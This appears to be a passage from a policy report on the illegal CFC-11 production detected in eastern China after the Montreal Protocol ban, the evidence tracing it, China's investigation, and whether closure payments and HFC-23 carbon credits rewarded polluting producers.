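The CFC plants that governments had declared appear to have stayed shut, but other producers broke the ban on making CFC-11. Reported production in developing countries was close to zero by 2010. A few years later, scientists found that far more CFC-11 was entering the air than old products could account for. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam manufacturers were using illegally made CFC-11. Emissions had fallen back by 2019, but Chinese authorities' raids found only a tiny fraction of the CFC-11 that must have been produced.

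### What governments reported

Developing countries made an average of 108,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in 1995–97, according to TEAP's 2019 report. Their output of CFC-11 alone peaked at 46,000 tonnes in 1997, halved by 2003 and fell to 360 tonnes in 2010, all for essential uses. Reported world production was 142 tonnes in 2014 and zero after that. The closures agreed by 1999 covered 71 percent of CFC production in developing and former communist countries, and later agreements and the 2010 deadline officially ended the rest.

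These figures come from governments, which can report only the production they know about. Some physical evidence supports them. Two of Russia's four CFC-11 producers still had part of their equipment in 2019, but the seals on it dated from 2000, when production stopped. Mexico converted its plants to HCFC-22 in 2005 and never dismantled them, because its agreement did not require it. Making CFCs in them again would have required imported CTC, the raw material, because Mexico has no supplier of its own. TEAP found no sign of significant illegal trade in CTC.

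The halon closures also seem to have lasted. *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), from the Ozone Secretariat (the treaty's administrative office), records governments' concern that aircraft operators could run short of halon-1301. It also records their efforts to make recycled halon easier to ship between countries. A large illegal supply would have made a shortage less likely.

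In China, small illegal CFC plants had appeared even while the legal ones were running. The environment agency found several before 2004, each able to make 100 to 200 tonnes a year, and dismantled them. Legal producers had usually reported them after noticing disturbances in the market. Companies with quotas had good reason to report illegal rivals, which took sales from them. After the last ordinary CFC plants closed in 2007, the Chinese government no longer had legal producers to report illegal ones.

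### The atmosphere stopped matching the reports

CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere on average, with a plausible range of 43 to 67. Scientists measure its concentration at remote stations, work out the total in the atmosphere and then calculate how much people must have released:

emissions = amount that breaks down − fall in the total

Suppose the atmosphere holds about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11. With a 52-year lifetime, about 96,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by 0.8 percent in a year, or 40,000 tonnes, people must have released about 56,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 0.5 percent, they must have released about 71,000 tonnes.

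This is close to what happened. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) puts the yearly decline at 0.8 percent for 2002–12 and about 0.5 percent for 2014–18. In the example, a longer lifetime would lower both emission figures by the same amount, so the difference would still be 15,000 tonnes. Scientists could therefore be more confident about the increase in emissions than about their level.

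Montzka and colleagues reported the increase in *Nature* in May 2018. They estimated that yearly emissions in 2014–16 were 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes higher than in 2002–12. Changes in the winds can also temporarily slow the decline in concentrations, so they needed other evidence. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which is what new emissions in the north would cause, because air takes time to mix across the equator. They also found strong signs that emissions had increased in eastern Asia, though they could not determine the size of that increase.

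The rise had begun in 2013, five years before anyone reported it publicly. Part of the delay was unavoidable, since scientists needed several years of data to tell a real increase from ordinary variation, but a company could make and sell a great deal of CFC-11 in that time.

### What foam makers told investigators

Before the ban, polyurethane foam was China's largest use of CFC-11. To make the foam, manufacturers mix two liquids that react to form plastic, and a "blowing agent" such as CFC-11 evaporates and fills the plastic with bubbles. Insulating foam has closed bubbles that hold most of the gas for decades.

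Reporters and campaigners went to the foam makers within weeks of the *Nature* article. One factory owner told the New York Times, "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent," as quoted in The China Project's *Reports confirm ozone-killing substance in Chinese factories* (2018). In July the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) published evidence from 18 companies in 10 provinces that had confirmed using CFC-11, according to Cooling Post, a refrigeration trade site. EIA later said that more than 85 percent of the companies it surveyed had confirmed using it, which would fit 18 out of 21.

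Producers and traders also told EIA's sources that most of the Chinese foam industry was still using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. YubaNet reported that some traders said companies made the chemical themselves, while others bought it from factories at undisclosed locations.

This is good evidence that the practice was widespread, but weaker evidence about the whole industry. Twenty or so companies are a small sample, and a trader selling a banned chemical has a reason to say that everyone buys it. EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg*, from later in 2018, describes independent laboratory tests that found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had already investigated. The tests confirmed what those companies had said about their own foam, but could not show how many others used CFC-11.

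The timing also makes sense, because limits on a substitute had helped to create a new market for CFC-11. After the first ban, many foam makers had switched to HCFC-141b, which is itself being phased out. China's use of it fell from 63,570 tonnes in 2011 to 34,202 in 2015, according to government figures. The smaller supply raised its price, and TEAP found that a factory could go back to CFC-11 with only slight changes to its recipe.

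### Tracing the emissions to eastern China

The monitoring stations at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, in Japan, lie downwind of eastern China. When polluted air passes over a station, its instruments record a brief rise above the background level. Scientists use weather data to work out where the air has been, then look for the pattern of emissions that best explains all the rises.

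Rigby and colleagues used this method in a second *Nature* article, in May 2019, and found that eastern mainland China released 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more per year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. The increase came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

Chipperfield and colleagues, reviewing all the evidence two years later, put the share at 60 percent, plus or minus 40 points, so eastern China could have caused as little as a fifth of the increase or nearly all of it. No other region with adequate monitoring showed a significant rise, but many populated regions had no station close enough to detect one. The remaining emissions could have come from western China or from another country.

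Global CFC-11 emissions then fell. According to UNEP, Montzka and another scientist showed governments preliminary signs of the decline in November 2019. Two *Nature* papers confirmed it in 2021. Global emissions were about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 and fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) in 2019. Eastern China's emissions fell by 10,000 tonnes (±3,000) between 2014–17 and 2019, about 60 percent of the global decline.

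Other chemicals followed a similar pattern. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of CTC rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–12 to 10,000 in 2014–17 and then returned to the earlier level. The region's emissions of CFC-12, which plants often make alongside CFC-11, fell suddenly around 2016. These regional figures are what one would expect if factories in or near eastern China had been making CFC-11 and then stopped, although the match is not exact and worldwide CTC emissions did not follow CFC-11 closely from year to year.

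### How much did the illegal plants make?

Emissions understate production because most of the CFC-11 stays in the foam. TEAP calculated that if foam factories release 1,000 tonnes while making insulation, at least another 3,000 tonnes remain in the product. At that ratio, 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year imply about 52,000 tonnes of production. TEAP's full model gave a range of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes.

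The panel later concluded that the illegal production had started well before 2012. The Ozone Secretariat's summary of the findings, *CFC-11*, gives these estimates.

| Years | Undisclosed CFC-11 production (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| 2007–12 | 10,000–40,000 |
| 2013–18 | 40,000–70,000 |
| 2019 | 15,000–40,000, possibly including recent stock |
| Total, 2007–19 | 320,000–700,000 |

If these figures are right, illegal producers may have made as much CFC-11 each year after 2012 as all developing countries had made legally at their peak. That would be a serious failure, even though the much larger CFC-12 industry did not come back.

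China alone is unlikely to have used enough CFC-11 to account for the upper end of the range. Its yearly use of HCFC-141b fell by about 27,000 tonnes between 2011 and 2017. Replacing all of that with CFC-11 would have taken about 32,000 tonnes, because foam makers need more CFC-11 by weight to produce the same volume of gas. Some of the rest could have been exported, since traders told EIA that CFC-11 was easy to export once mixed into polyol, one of the two liquids used to make the foam. New foam factories could also have used CFC-11 from the start.

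The early estimate is even less certain, because it depends on emissions in 2007–12 being higher than a model of old foam and equipment predicts. TEAP's model also consistently underestimates CFC-12 emissions, and the panel thought a significant return to using CFC-12 as a refrigerant was unlikely. At least some of the CFC-11 gap before 2012 could therefore be an error in the model.

### What kind of plant could have made it?

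TEAP examined 22 ways of making CFC-11 and considered two most likely: very small plants making one batch at a time, and large plants built for other chemicals. The table combines TEAP's estimates of plant size with the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year that the producers would have needed to make.

| Type of plant | Output of each plant (tonnes a year) | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Very small batch plant | 100–2,000 | 20–700 |
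| New or reassembled small plant | 6,000–10,000 | 4–12 |
| Large HCFC-22 or HFC-32 plant | 30,000–50,000 | 1–3 |

(HFC-32 is a newer refrigerant that does not harm ozone.)

A very small plant costs little to set up because its owner can rent a building, keep the chemicals in drums and cylinders, and do without expensive pumps and automatic controls. But it would take many of these plants to make so much CFC-11, and TEAP doubted that they alone could have made it all.

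One large plant could have made most of the CFC-11. China and the European Union each had enough spare HCFC-22 capacity in 2013–16 to make more than 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. After governments described how they monitored their HCFC-22 plants, TEAP judged those plants an unlikely source but kept them on the list because the conversion is technically easy. HFC-32 plants had less oversight. China's promise to list its HCFC plants every year did not cover them, and governments were not yet reporting HFC-32 production under the treaty. The world had about 50,000 tonnes of spare HFC-32 capacity in 2012–16, and 20,000 tonnes would have been enough to make 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11.

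The raw material points to China more clearly than the plants do. Making 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 takes 45,000 to 120,000 tonnes of CTC, depending on how much CFC-12 the plant makes at the same time. Producers in several regions could have supplied enough CTC for a small CFC-11 plant, but TEAP found that only China's chloromethane plants, the main source of CTC, had the spare capacity to supply production on this scale. European plants that use a different process could also have made some CTC, but there was no evidence of large shipments from them.

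### China's investigation

In 2019, China told the other governments that it had fully met its obligations and had phased out about 108,000 tonnes of CFCs. Its submission, which TEAP reproduces, includes a market survey of the foam industry. As companies used less HCFC-141b, they used more hydrocarbons, HFCs and water, and foam output grew from 1.35 million tonnes in 2011 to 1.73 million in 2017. This seems to leave no gap for illegal CFC-11 to fill.

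But officials appear to have calculated the foam output from the blowing agents that companies reported. The submission gives the usual proportion of each agent in a polyol mix. Dividing the reported tonnages by those proportions gives the total amount of mix, and the stated foam output is 2.1 to 2.3 times that amount every year. Foam made with illegal CFC-11 would then be missing from both sides of the comparison, and the two sides would match however much of that foam was made.

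According to enforcement records, Chinese authorities penalised 24 cases of illegal production of ozone-depleting chemicals, 44 of illegal use and 5 of illegal sale between 2010 and mid-2018. Fourteen of the production cases involved CFC-11, and officials destroyed about 84 tonnes of it. Some officials had therefore probably found illegal CFC-11 plants well before the first *Nature* article.

In August 2018 China's environment ministry began a nationwide inspection. It demolished two CFC-11 factories, in Henan and Liaoning provinces, and seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 and 177.6 tonnes of raw materials. Police took over the Henan case, while the Liaoning suspects fled and were still wanted in 2019. EIA's Clare Perry later told Cooling Post that China had found three illegal production sites in all, which were too small to explain the emissions.

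China reported destroying or seizing about 114 tonnes of CFC-11 in total, less than 0.3 percent of one year's illegal production at TEAP's lowest estimate for 2013–18. Inspectors find only what is on the site when they arrive, so a plant could have made many times what they seized. Even so, a few plants of the size China reported could not have supplied the industry that EIA described.

The two investigations also differed on how many companies were using CFC-11. According to Dialogue Earth, a Chinese embassy official wrote that inspectors had looked into 19 foam manufacturers and one business cluster and found one company using it, with six cases still open. EIA had found it at almost every company it contacted. EIA may have chosen companies it already suspected, but the inspectors came after newspapers around the world had reported the story, when offenders had reason to stop or hide their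 CFC-11. The fall in emissions suggests that many did stop. If so, the raids and publicity may have worked mainly by deterring companies that inspectors never caught.

The Executive Committee discussed the emissions in December 2018 and asked the Fund's secretariat to describe its rules for monitoring and verification, and to review the licensing and quota systems that countries had set up with the Fund's help. This review of procedures could not by itself establish who had made the CFC-11. When TEAP asked for proof of dismantling, China supplied details of several recent HCFC closures but said it was still collecting the reports for 2003–13, the period that covers its last CFC plants.

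According to EIA (2021), some governments wanted answers about this case, while others wanted to concentrate on preventing another.

### Old stocks, new firms or paid firms?

Leaks from old products cannot explain the increase. About 1.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 from earlier production remained in foam, cooling equipment and landfills, and it escapes slowly. To match the measured emissions without any new production, TEAP had to assume that foam lost 24 percent of its CFC-11 every year after 2012 and cooling equipment 15 percent. In western Europe, old products as a whole were losing only 3 to 4 percent a year. TEAP knew of no change in demolition or waste disposal that could have raised losses that much. Old foam was also concentrated in Europe and North America, and it does not release CTC. Forgotten drums of CFC-11 are no more plausible as the source, because storing so much for years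 would have cost more than it was worth.

New, unlicensed producers certainly made some of the CFC-11. Chinese officials found some of these producers, and traders described others. The problem was not new, since China had closed small plants of this kind before 2004. It is still uncertain whether the new producers made most of the CFC-11 or only a small share.

The Chinese cases, EIA's interviews and TEAP's report contain no evidence linking the illegal CFC-11 to a company that the Fund had paid to close. Such companies could still have been involved, since investigators never found the source of most of the CFC-11. Former CFC producers had the skills to make it, and some had related plants and easy access to CTC. TEAP's revised starting date of 2007 is also the year China shut its last ordinary CFC plants.

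If TEAP is right about the date, China may have broken its production limit while the World Bank was still auditing it. China's agreement allowed 7,400 tonnes of CFC production in 2008, so the country exceeded its limit if the illegal plants were there and made even 10,000 tonnes that year, the lowest estimate. But the stations recorded no rise in eastern China until after 2012, and the 2008 estimate may partly reflect the flaws in the model.

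The location of the emissions is weak evidence of who made the CFC-11, even though at least two of the fourteen plants dismantled under China's 1999 plan were in Shandong and Hebei, the provinces where emissions rose most. The air measurements mostly detect gas escaping from foam factories, which could have bought their CFC-11 anywhere in the country. A well-run CFC plant loses about 0.5 percent of its output, and even a crude illegal one loses no more than about 10 percent.

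A large chemical company also had more to lose than a backyard producer, because getting caught could have ended its legal refrigerant business. This makes it less likely that a company that had been paid to close deliberately restarted production, though it is not a strong argument if the company thought nobody would check its HFC-32 plant.

Some of the producers may have belonged fully to neither group. TEAP considered it possible that someone had reassembled equipment from closed plants at a new site, and noted that finding trained staff would be difficult. Former employees of a closed CFC plant would have been an obvious choice. If a few of them set up on their own, the original company could have kept its promise while they used what they had learned there to make CFC-11.

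The evidence therefore gives some confidence that new production took place and that new firms were part of the cause. Firms that had been paid to close may also have restarted, but this has not been proven. For the Fund, the distinction matters more for judging who broke the agreement than for judging whether it worked, because China's promise covered the whole country.

### The damage and the response

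The extra emissions did fairly little damage to the ozone layer because they fell so soon after they were discovered. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 were released in 2012–19. The low end applies if emissions would otherwise have continued their earlier trend, and the high end if they would have followed TEAP's model of old products. The release will delay the ozone layer's return to its 1980 level by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica.

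The Ozone Secretariat estimates that the illegal production added about 300,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 held in old products, an increase of 20 percent. Unless someone collects and destroys it, that CFC-11 will leak from the foam over decades, even if factories no longer use it.

China has since developed laboratory methods for detecting CFC-11 in products, so inspectors can test foam even after the drums of the chemical are gone. According to IGSD (2024), a research institute, an amended national regulation on ozone-depleting substances took effect on 1 March 2024 and also covers the phase-down of HFCs.

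The treaty's members were slower to act on measuring the air. In 2018 they asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXX/3*), and in 2019 they turned to the treaty's enforcement procedures. IISD reported that a pilot project supported by the European Union then looked for gaps in the monitoring network and sites for new stations. In November 2025 governments gave the Ozone Secretariat $100,000 to continue assessing sites and asked the Executive Committee to consider paying for trial stations.

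In July 2026, eight years after the first *Nature* article, the Committee agreed to set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional monitoring and to make the World Meteorological Organization an implementing agency (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026). The pilots will cost about 6 percent of what the Fund agreed to pay China to close its CFC plants, which seems a modest price for checking whether such closures last. Another $1.8 million will keep three existing stations running.

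New stations would make it faster to notice illegal production and narrow down its source. They cannot identify the factory, so a government still has to send inspectors once the measurements point to a province. Participation is also voluntary, and a country with something to hide may refuse a station. Its neighbours can still agree to host one. The measurements that exposed the emissions from eastern China came from South Korea and Japan.

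## Did payment reward firms for building or keeping harmful capacity?

The illegal CFC-11 makers sought ordinary profit. A company could also have gained from the buyouts legally, by building a plant or keeping an old one running to be paid to close it. The Fund's rules made this difficult with CFCs, but governments loosened them for the chemicals that came next. A separate carbon-credit scheme showed how badly such payments can go wrong.

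### How a buyout can create what it closes

Suppose a refrigerant plant would cost $10 million to build, and its profits before the treaty deadline are worth $8 million today. A firm would not build it for those profits alone. If the firm also expects a closure payment worth $4 million, building the plant yields a $2 million gain. The plant then pollutes for several years until donors spend $4 million to close it, even though it was built only because they pay for closures.

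An owner can also gain by keeping an old plant open. If a plant loses $300,000 a year and its owner expects to receive $2 million for closing it in three years, running it until then would lose $900,000 but leave the owner $1.1 million better off than closing it at once. If compensation covered only lost profit, this owner would receive nothing. China's auction chose the lowest bids, and the owners of the least profitable plants could bid lowest. This saved money, but some of the payments probably went to plants that were about to close anyway.

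The ability to produce CFCs and halons may be enough for a government to win payment. China and India won the promise of funding in 1990 partly because they could have stayed outside the Montreal Protocol and expanded production. The more harm a country could do, the more its agreement is worth to donors, which gives other countries a reason to acquire the same ability.

### The Fund's defences

The Fund's clearest defence was a cut-off date. The Multilateral Fund's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) records that the Committee would not consider projects to convert "any ODS-capacity installed after 28 July 1995", where ODS stands for ozone-depleting substances. That was the last day of the Committee's July meeting, so companies had no time to build a new plant before the cut-off. In the example above, the rule removes the $4 million, so the plant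 is no longer worth building.

The date did not exclude plants built in the previous five years, when companies already knew that governments had promised to cover the cost of retiring equipment. The wording also suits factories that used CFCs better than plants that made them, since a CFC plant usually closes rather than converts. At the end of 1995, guidelines for producers were still on the Committee's agenda.

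Other rules from that year stopped companies from profiting in different ways. The Fund would not pay for avoidable technological upgrades, so companies could not use a conversion grant to modernise. It also cut grants to companies that exported to industrialised countries. A company that exported up to 10 percent of its output there could receive the full amount, one that exported 40 percent lost 30 percent of its grant, and one that exported more than 70 percent got nothing. Without these cuts, a manufacturer could have moved to a developing country, kept supplying its old customers and then asked the Fund to pay for its conversion.

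Basing the price on past output was another protection, because a new plant that had produced nothing would have no sales for an auditor to verify. But it also made output in the reference years more valuable. If a country's payment followed its average output over three years, an extra kilogram made in one of those years would raise the average by a third of a kilogram. At India's price of $3.63 a kilogram, that is worth $1.21, more than half the $2.20 advertised price that TEAP later found for CFC-11. The real incentive was smaller because the two sides negotiated the total instead of applying a formula.

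Chinese halon output doubled in the three years to 1997, the last of the treaty's reference years. Producers may have been trying to raise their baseline, but fast-growing demand for fire extinguishers could also explain the increase. There is no good evidence that anyone built a CFC or halon plant to collect closure payments.

For producers, the fixed national sum was probably a better safeguard against rewarding new plants than the cut-off date. Once China had agreed to close its entire CFC industry for $150 million, building another plant could not increase the payment. It would only have given the government one more plant to close and put the next tranche at risk. This safeguard worked only after the agreement was made, and only for the chemicals the agreement covered.

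### The rules changed for HCFCs

The Committee anticipated that firms converting to HCFCs might have to convert again. In 1995 it told implementing agencies to presume against HCFCs when planning conversions. An agency that still wanted to use them in refrigerator foam had to justify the choice and estimate what a second conversion might cost. According to UNEP, the Committee also recorded how much HCFC-141b its own projects had introduced so that it could exclude that amount from later funding.

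In 2007, governments brought the end of HCFCs in developing countries forward by ten years, to 2030, with a small allowance for repairs until 2040. UNEP records that at the same time they directed the Committee to change its rules on plants built after 1995 and on second conversions. The Committee later set a new cut-off date of 21 September 2007, the day governments agreed to the faster timetable.

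There was a good case for moving the cut-off date. Much of the HCFC industry had grown up after 1995, and developing countries would hardly have accepted an earlier phase-out deadline if the Fund had refused to help most of their factories. But the change also made companies that had ignored the first cut-off date eligible for payment. Other companies could conclude that governments would not stick to a cut-off date, in which case it would not discourage them from building.

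India's production agreement should have been simpler, because its $82 million already covered the eventual closure of HCFC capacity. Donors could reasonably say that they had already paid for the closures, but India could reply that in 1999 it had not agreed to complete them by 2030. The companies involved had also changed. The 1999 money was mainly for four CFC companies, but five Indian companies were making HCFC-22 by 2016, so at least one was not among the four.

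India asked the Fund for a technical audit of its HCFC plants. Committee members had the planned Indian project removed from the Fund's business plan, and TEAP reports no agreement on the audit up to the Committee's December 2025 meeting. So far, the 1999 clause seems to have kept donors from paying again.

### China's HCFC agreement

China had no such clause, since its CFC deal covered only CFC capacity. China made 92 percent of developing countries' HCFCs when it reached a new agreement with the Fund in 2013. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) put the price at up to $380 million, while TEAP gives the agreement's ceiling as $385 million. China would get the first $95 million over four years for freezing its HCFC output and then cutting it by 10 percent.

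The agreement also required China to retire surplus capacity that it was not using. An agreement can require this without paying extra for the idle plants, so the requirement alone does not show that China was paid for plants nobody needed, as critics fear. If the deal had left those plants out, China could have shut the working lines, collected the money and started up the idle ones. Including them would be harmful if it raised the price, but the price does not look high. TEAP cites an overall cost of 86 cents a kilogram for the HCFC deal, against an average of $3.45 for the CFC closures. Measured by ozone damage, however, the HCFC deal was much more expensive, because a kilogram of HCFC does much less harm.

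Feedstock was another possible loophole, since the treaty does not limit HCFC-22 made as a raw material for other chemicals. A company could have taken the closure money, kept the plant and sold the same gas to a plastics maker, losing very little. The Committee had studied such switches in 2009, including how to ensure they were permanent. Under the 2013 agreement, China had to dismantle the production capacity it was paid to close, and plants that received money could not switch to making feedstock.

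By 2026 the Committee had approved $162 million of the $385 million maximum, and auditors had found China within its limits for 2024. TEAP lists another $47 million for the third stage, spread over six years. If nothing else is added, China will receive about $209 million, a little over half the maximum. A maximum is easier on donors than a promised sum, because they can pay less if demand falls and plants close for other reasons. But donors also have to bargain again at each stage with a country that can use its working plants as a threat.

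TEAP's estimate for the whole Fund in 2027–29 is $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion, of which only $23.5 million is for closing HCFC production. Governments discussed the estimate in July 2026 and planned to negotiate the budget that November, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

China is the only one of seven producers to receive separate money for closing HCFC plants, so the other six give a rough idea of what happens without it. The output figures in the table come from TEAP.

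| Country | HCFC baseline (ODP tonnes) | Output in 2024 (ODP tonnes) | Change | Money for closing HCFC plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29,122 | 11,432 | −61% | $162 million approved |
| India | 2,400 | 1,362 | −43% | part of the 1999 CFC deal |
| Mexico | 697 | 176 | −75% | none |
| South Korea | 395 | 231 | −42% | none |
| Argentina | 225 | 100 | −55% | none |
| Venezuela | 123 | 0 | −100% | none |
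| North Korea | 28 | 22 | −22% | none |

The treaty required a cut of 35 percent by 2020. Every country except North Korea was meeting that requirement in 2024, most of them without a new closure payment. At a treaty meeting in 2013, one speaker had called the plants still without funding "a significant unknown factor", according to UNEP. The 2024 figures suggest that this worry was overstated. They do not show that China would have made the same cuts without payment, because the other countries were small producers whose customers could buy from China, and China cut its own output well beyond the requirement.

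### Was anyone paid twice?

Swing plants were the most awkward case because they could keep making HCFC-22 after their CFC production ended. In 2008 the Committee agreed on several points about closing HCFC production but not on these plants, which it was still discussing the next year. Donors could object that they had already paid the owner once and that the same reactor was still running. The owner could answer that the first payment had covered lost CFC profits, and that closing the plant would now mean losing the HCFC profits too.

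Both arguments are reasonable, and the better one depends on what the price in the first agreement assumed. A second payment covers the same loss twice if that price assumed the plant would shut completely, but it covers a new loss if the price allowed for future HCFC-22 sales. The Fund usually approved one total without a breakdown, so it was very hard to settle years later which was the case.

The Committee avoided the problem for Argentina and Mexico by dealing with their HCFC-22 production as part of its work on HFC-23, a by-product, and paying to control the HFC-23. The Fund's secretariat had compared the cost of burning HFC-23 with the cost of closing swing plants. Both countries have therefore received money related to CFC plants and then to HCFC-22 plants, although the second payment was for cleaner production rather than lost sales.

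Some factories that use the chemicals can be paid more than once. Under cost rules that the Committee agreed in December 2024, a factory that replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs can get help to replace the HFCs too. HFCs do not harm ozone, but many of them warm the climate strongly, and governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase them down. Refusing to help would be harsh on a factory that had adopted what was then an accepted substitute, and it might lead other factories to delay switching until a perfect substitute was available. But a company has less reason to choose a lasting substitute if the Fund will help pay to replace a temporary one.

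### What the HFC rules offer producers

In the 2016 Kigali decision, governments set new cut-off dates of 1 January 2020 for most developing countries and 1 January 2024 for India and nine others with a later timetable. Companies therefore had more than three years to build plants that would qualify, or more than seven in India's group, whereas the 1995 cut-off had applied almost at once.

UNEP's list of what producers can claim includes lost profit from closing or cutting production, compensation for workers, dismantling, research and patents. It also includes converting a plant to make climate-friendly substitutes, if that is feasible and cost-effective. The 1990 list kept lost profit and conversion apart, but they now appear together, so the Committee will have to make sure it doesn't pay an owner for both on the same plant. The Committee will decide on compensation case by case, after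 countries have officially reported their production.

India's HFC output rose 78 percent between 2021 and 2024, from 26,173 to 46,500 tonnes. Output in 2024, 2025 and 2026 counts towards India's baseline, so producing more in those years raises its later limit and perhaps its claim for compensation. India also needs far more air conditioning than it has, which could easily explain the rise. Because the rise overlaps with the baseline period, the Committee has good reason to look at sales as well as production before it pays for any of this growth.

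Donors currently have few HFC production cuts to pay for. According to TEAP's output figures, China was about 17 percent below its HFC baseline in 2024 and India about 32 percent below its estimated one. TEAP therefore allowed only $2 million for production in 2027–29, all of it for preparing plans. The baselines are generous because they add 65 percent of each country's HCFC baseline to its recent HFC output. If donors later paid for cuts measured from the baseline, part of the money would pay for no actual reduction in output.

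### The HFC-23 credits

The clearest case of payment encouraging pollution involves HFC-23, an unintended by-product of making HCFC-22. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The payments were made under the Clean Development Mechanism, not by the Multilateral Fund. The mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let industrialised countries buy credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries.

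Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, and the scheme counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the accepted figure at the time. The table uses a hypothetical plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and sells it for $2 a kilogram, with credits priced at $10 each. The destruction costs are running costs of $1.80 to $4.37 a kilogram, which a consultant later estimated for the Fund.

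| | 3% of output becomes HFC-23 | 1% of output becomes HFC-23 |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 to destroy | 300 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Cost of destroying it | $0.5–1.3 million | $0.2–0.4 million |
| Income from credits | $35.1 million | $11.7 million |
| Sales of HCFC-22 | $20 million | $20 million |

The wasteful plant earns more from its waste than from its product. Reducing that waste from 3 percent to 1 percent would lower the company's earnings by over $23 million a year.

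Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that HCFC-22 producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. Buyers were set to pay about €4.7 billion for reductions that would have cost less than €100 million to make directly.

The scheme had safeguards much like the Fund's. Only plants that had produced HCFC-22 in the early 2000s qualified, and they could not earn credits on more HCFC-22 than they had made then. Lambert Schneider examined the plants' own monitoring data in *Climate Policy* in 2011 and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Their total HCFC-22 output also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's limits. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015 that Russian plants under a related Kyoto scheme had also raised their waste gas to unprecedented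 levels once they could earn credits from it.

A cut-off date can therefore keep out new plants and still give the owners of old ones a strong reason to produce as much as the rules allow. EIA's *India acts on HFC-23 super-pollutant as Montreal Protocol negotiations enter critical phase* also concludes that the credits encouraged extra HCFC-22 production. This worked against the Fund, which was about to pay for closing HCFC-22 plants. In 2008 the Committee asked its secretariat how much HCFC-22 production could earn credits. The amount mattered because an owner could have claimed the credit income as part of the profit lost by closing.

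In 2011 the mechanism's board lowered the maximum waste it would credit from 3 percent of HCFC-22 output to 1 percent. That removed the reward for running a plant badly, but as the table shows, the credits could still be worth many times the cost of destroying the waste. The European Union, the main buyer, barred companies from using HFC-23 credits to cover their emissions after 2012.

HFC-23 emissions continued after the payments ended. NRDC, an American environmental group, points to a gap between reported and measured emissions that is clear from around 2014. Reported emissions fell sharply that year, but atmospheric measurements showed no such drop. Northern and eastern China may account for 20 to 50 percent of the gap. Some plants may have stopped running their incinerators when the payments ended, although the measurements cannot show why a plant released the gas.

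India took a cheaper approach in 2016 by ordering its five HCFC-22 producers to capture and burn their HFC-23. It expected the order to prevent emissions equivalent to almost half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over 15 years. Since 2020 the Montreal Protocol has also required producers to destroy the gas as far as practicable.

The Fund now helps pay for destroying HFC-23, but it bases its payments on the cost of the work, not on the climate value of the gas. It approved $2.3 million for Argentina and $3.8 million for Mexico, or $6.28 and $4.19 per kilogram of HFC-23. That is 28 to 42 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. At those rates, no company would make extra HFC-23 to get paid for destroying it.

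Mexico's reported HFC-23 emissions fell from 128.5 tonnes in 2021 to less than a kilogram in 2024, and Argentina's fell from 33 tonnes to zero. EIA (2025) doubts such figures because some gas escapes even from plants with the best equipment. India has also reported zero since 2021, yet TEAP included an Indian HFC-23 project in its estimate for 2027–29. If India's figures are right, the Fund would be paying for something Indian companies already do by law.

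### Was it fair to pay the polluters?

Even if no company built a plant for the money, the Fund paid firms whose products had damaged the ozone layer and gave nothing to companies that had never made CFCs.

Nigeria wanted to study whether it could make hydrocarbon refrigerants, which do not harm ozone and barely warm the climate. According to EIA (2026), the secretariat said that only the Fund's production-sector budget could cover the cost of making them, and noted that Nigeria had never produced HCFCs or HFCs. Nigeria dropped the study from its plan. EIA objected, fairly, that only countries that had made harmful chemicals would get help to make clean ones. The rule follows from paying incremental costs, but it leaves Nigeria dependent on imports because it had no harmful production to give up.

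The usual reply is that delay would have cost more than the payments. China's government expects its HCFC closures to prevent emissions equal to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the full $385 million, that is about 5 cents a tonne. Much of the reduction would have happened anyway under the treaty, so the cost per tonne prevented by the money is higher. EIA cites estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide as high as $185 a tonne. At that figure, the avoided damage would match the full payment if the money prevented about 2 million tonnes, or 0.03 percent of the expected total.

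On those numbers, letting China's plants run for even a few extra months to avoid rewarding their owners would have been foolish. But the same calculation would justify almost any price, and producers can do it too. If donors will pay up to the value of the damage, owning something dangerous becomes very profitable. In the HFC-23 example, even $10 a tonne made the waste worth more than the product. Paying no more than the cost of stopping keeps most of the benefit while removing most of the incentive to build or keep harmful plants. The harm from delay is also no reason to turn away a country like Nigeria, which had no plants to close and was asking for help to make a clean refrigerant.

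## Where else have producers been paid to stop, and what happened?

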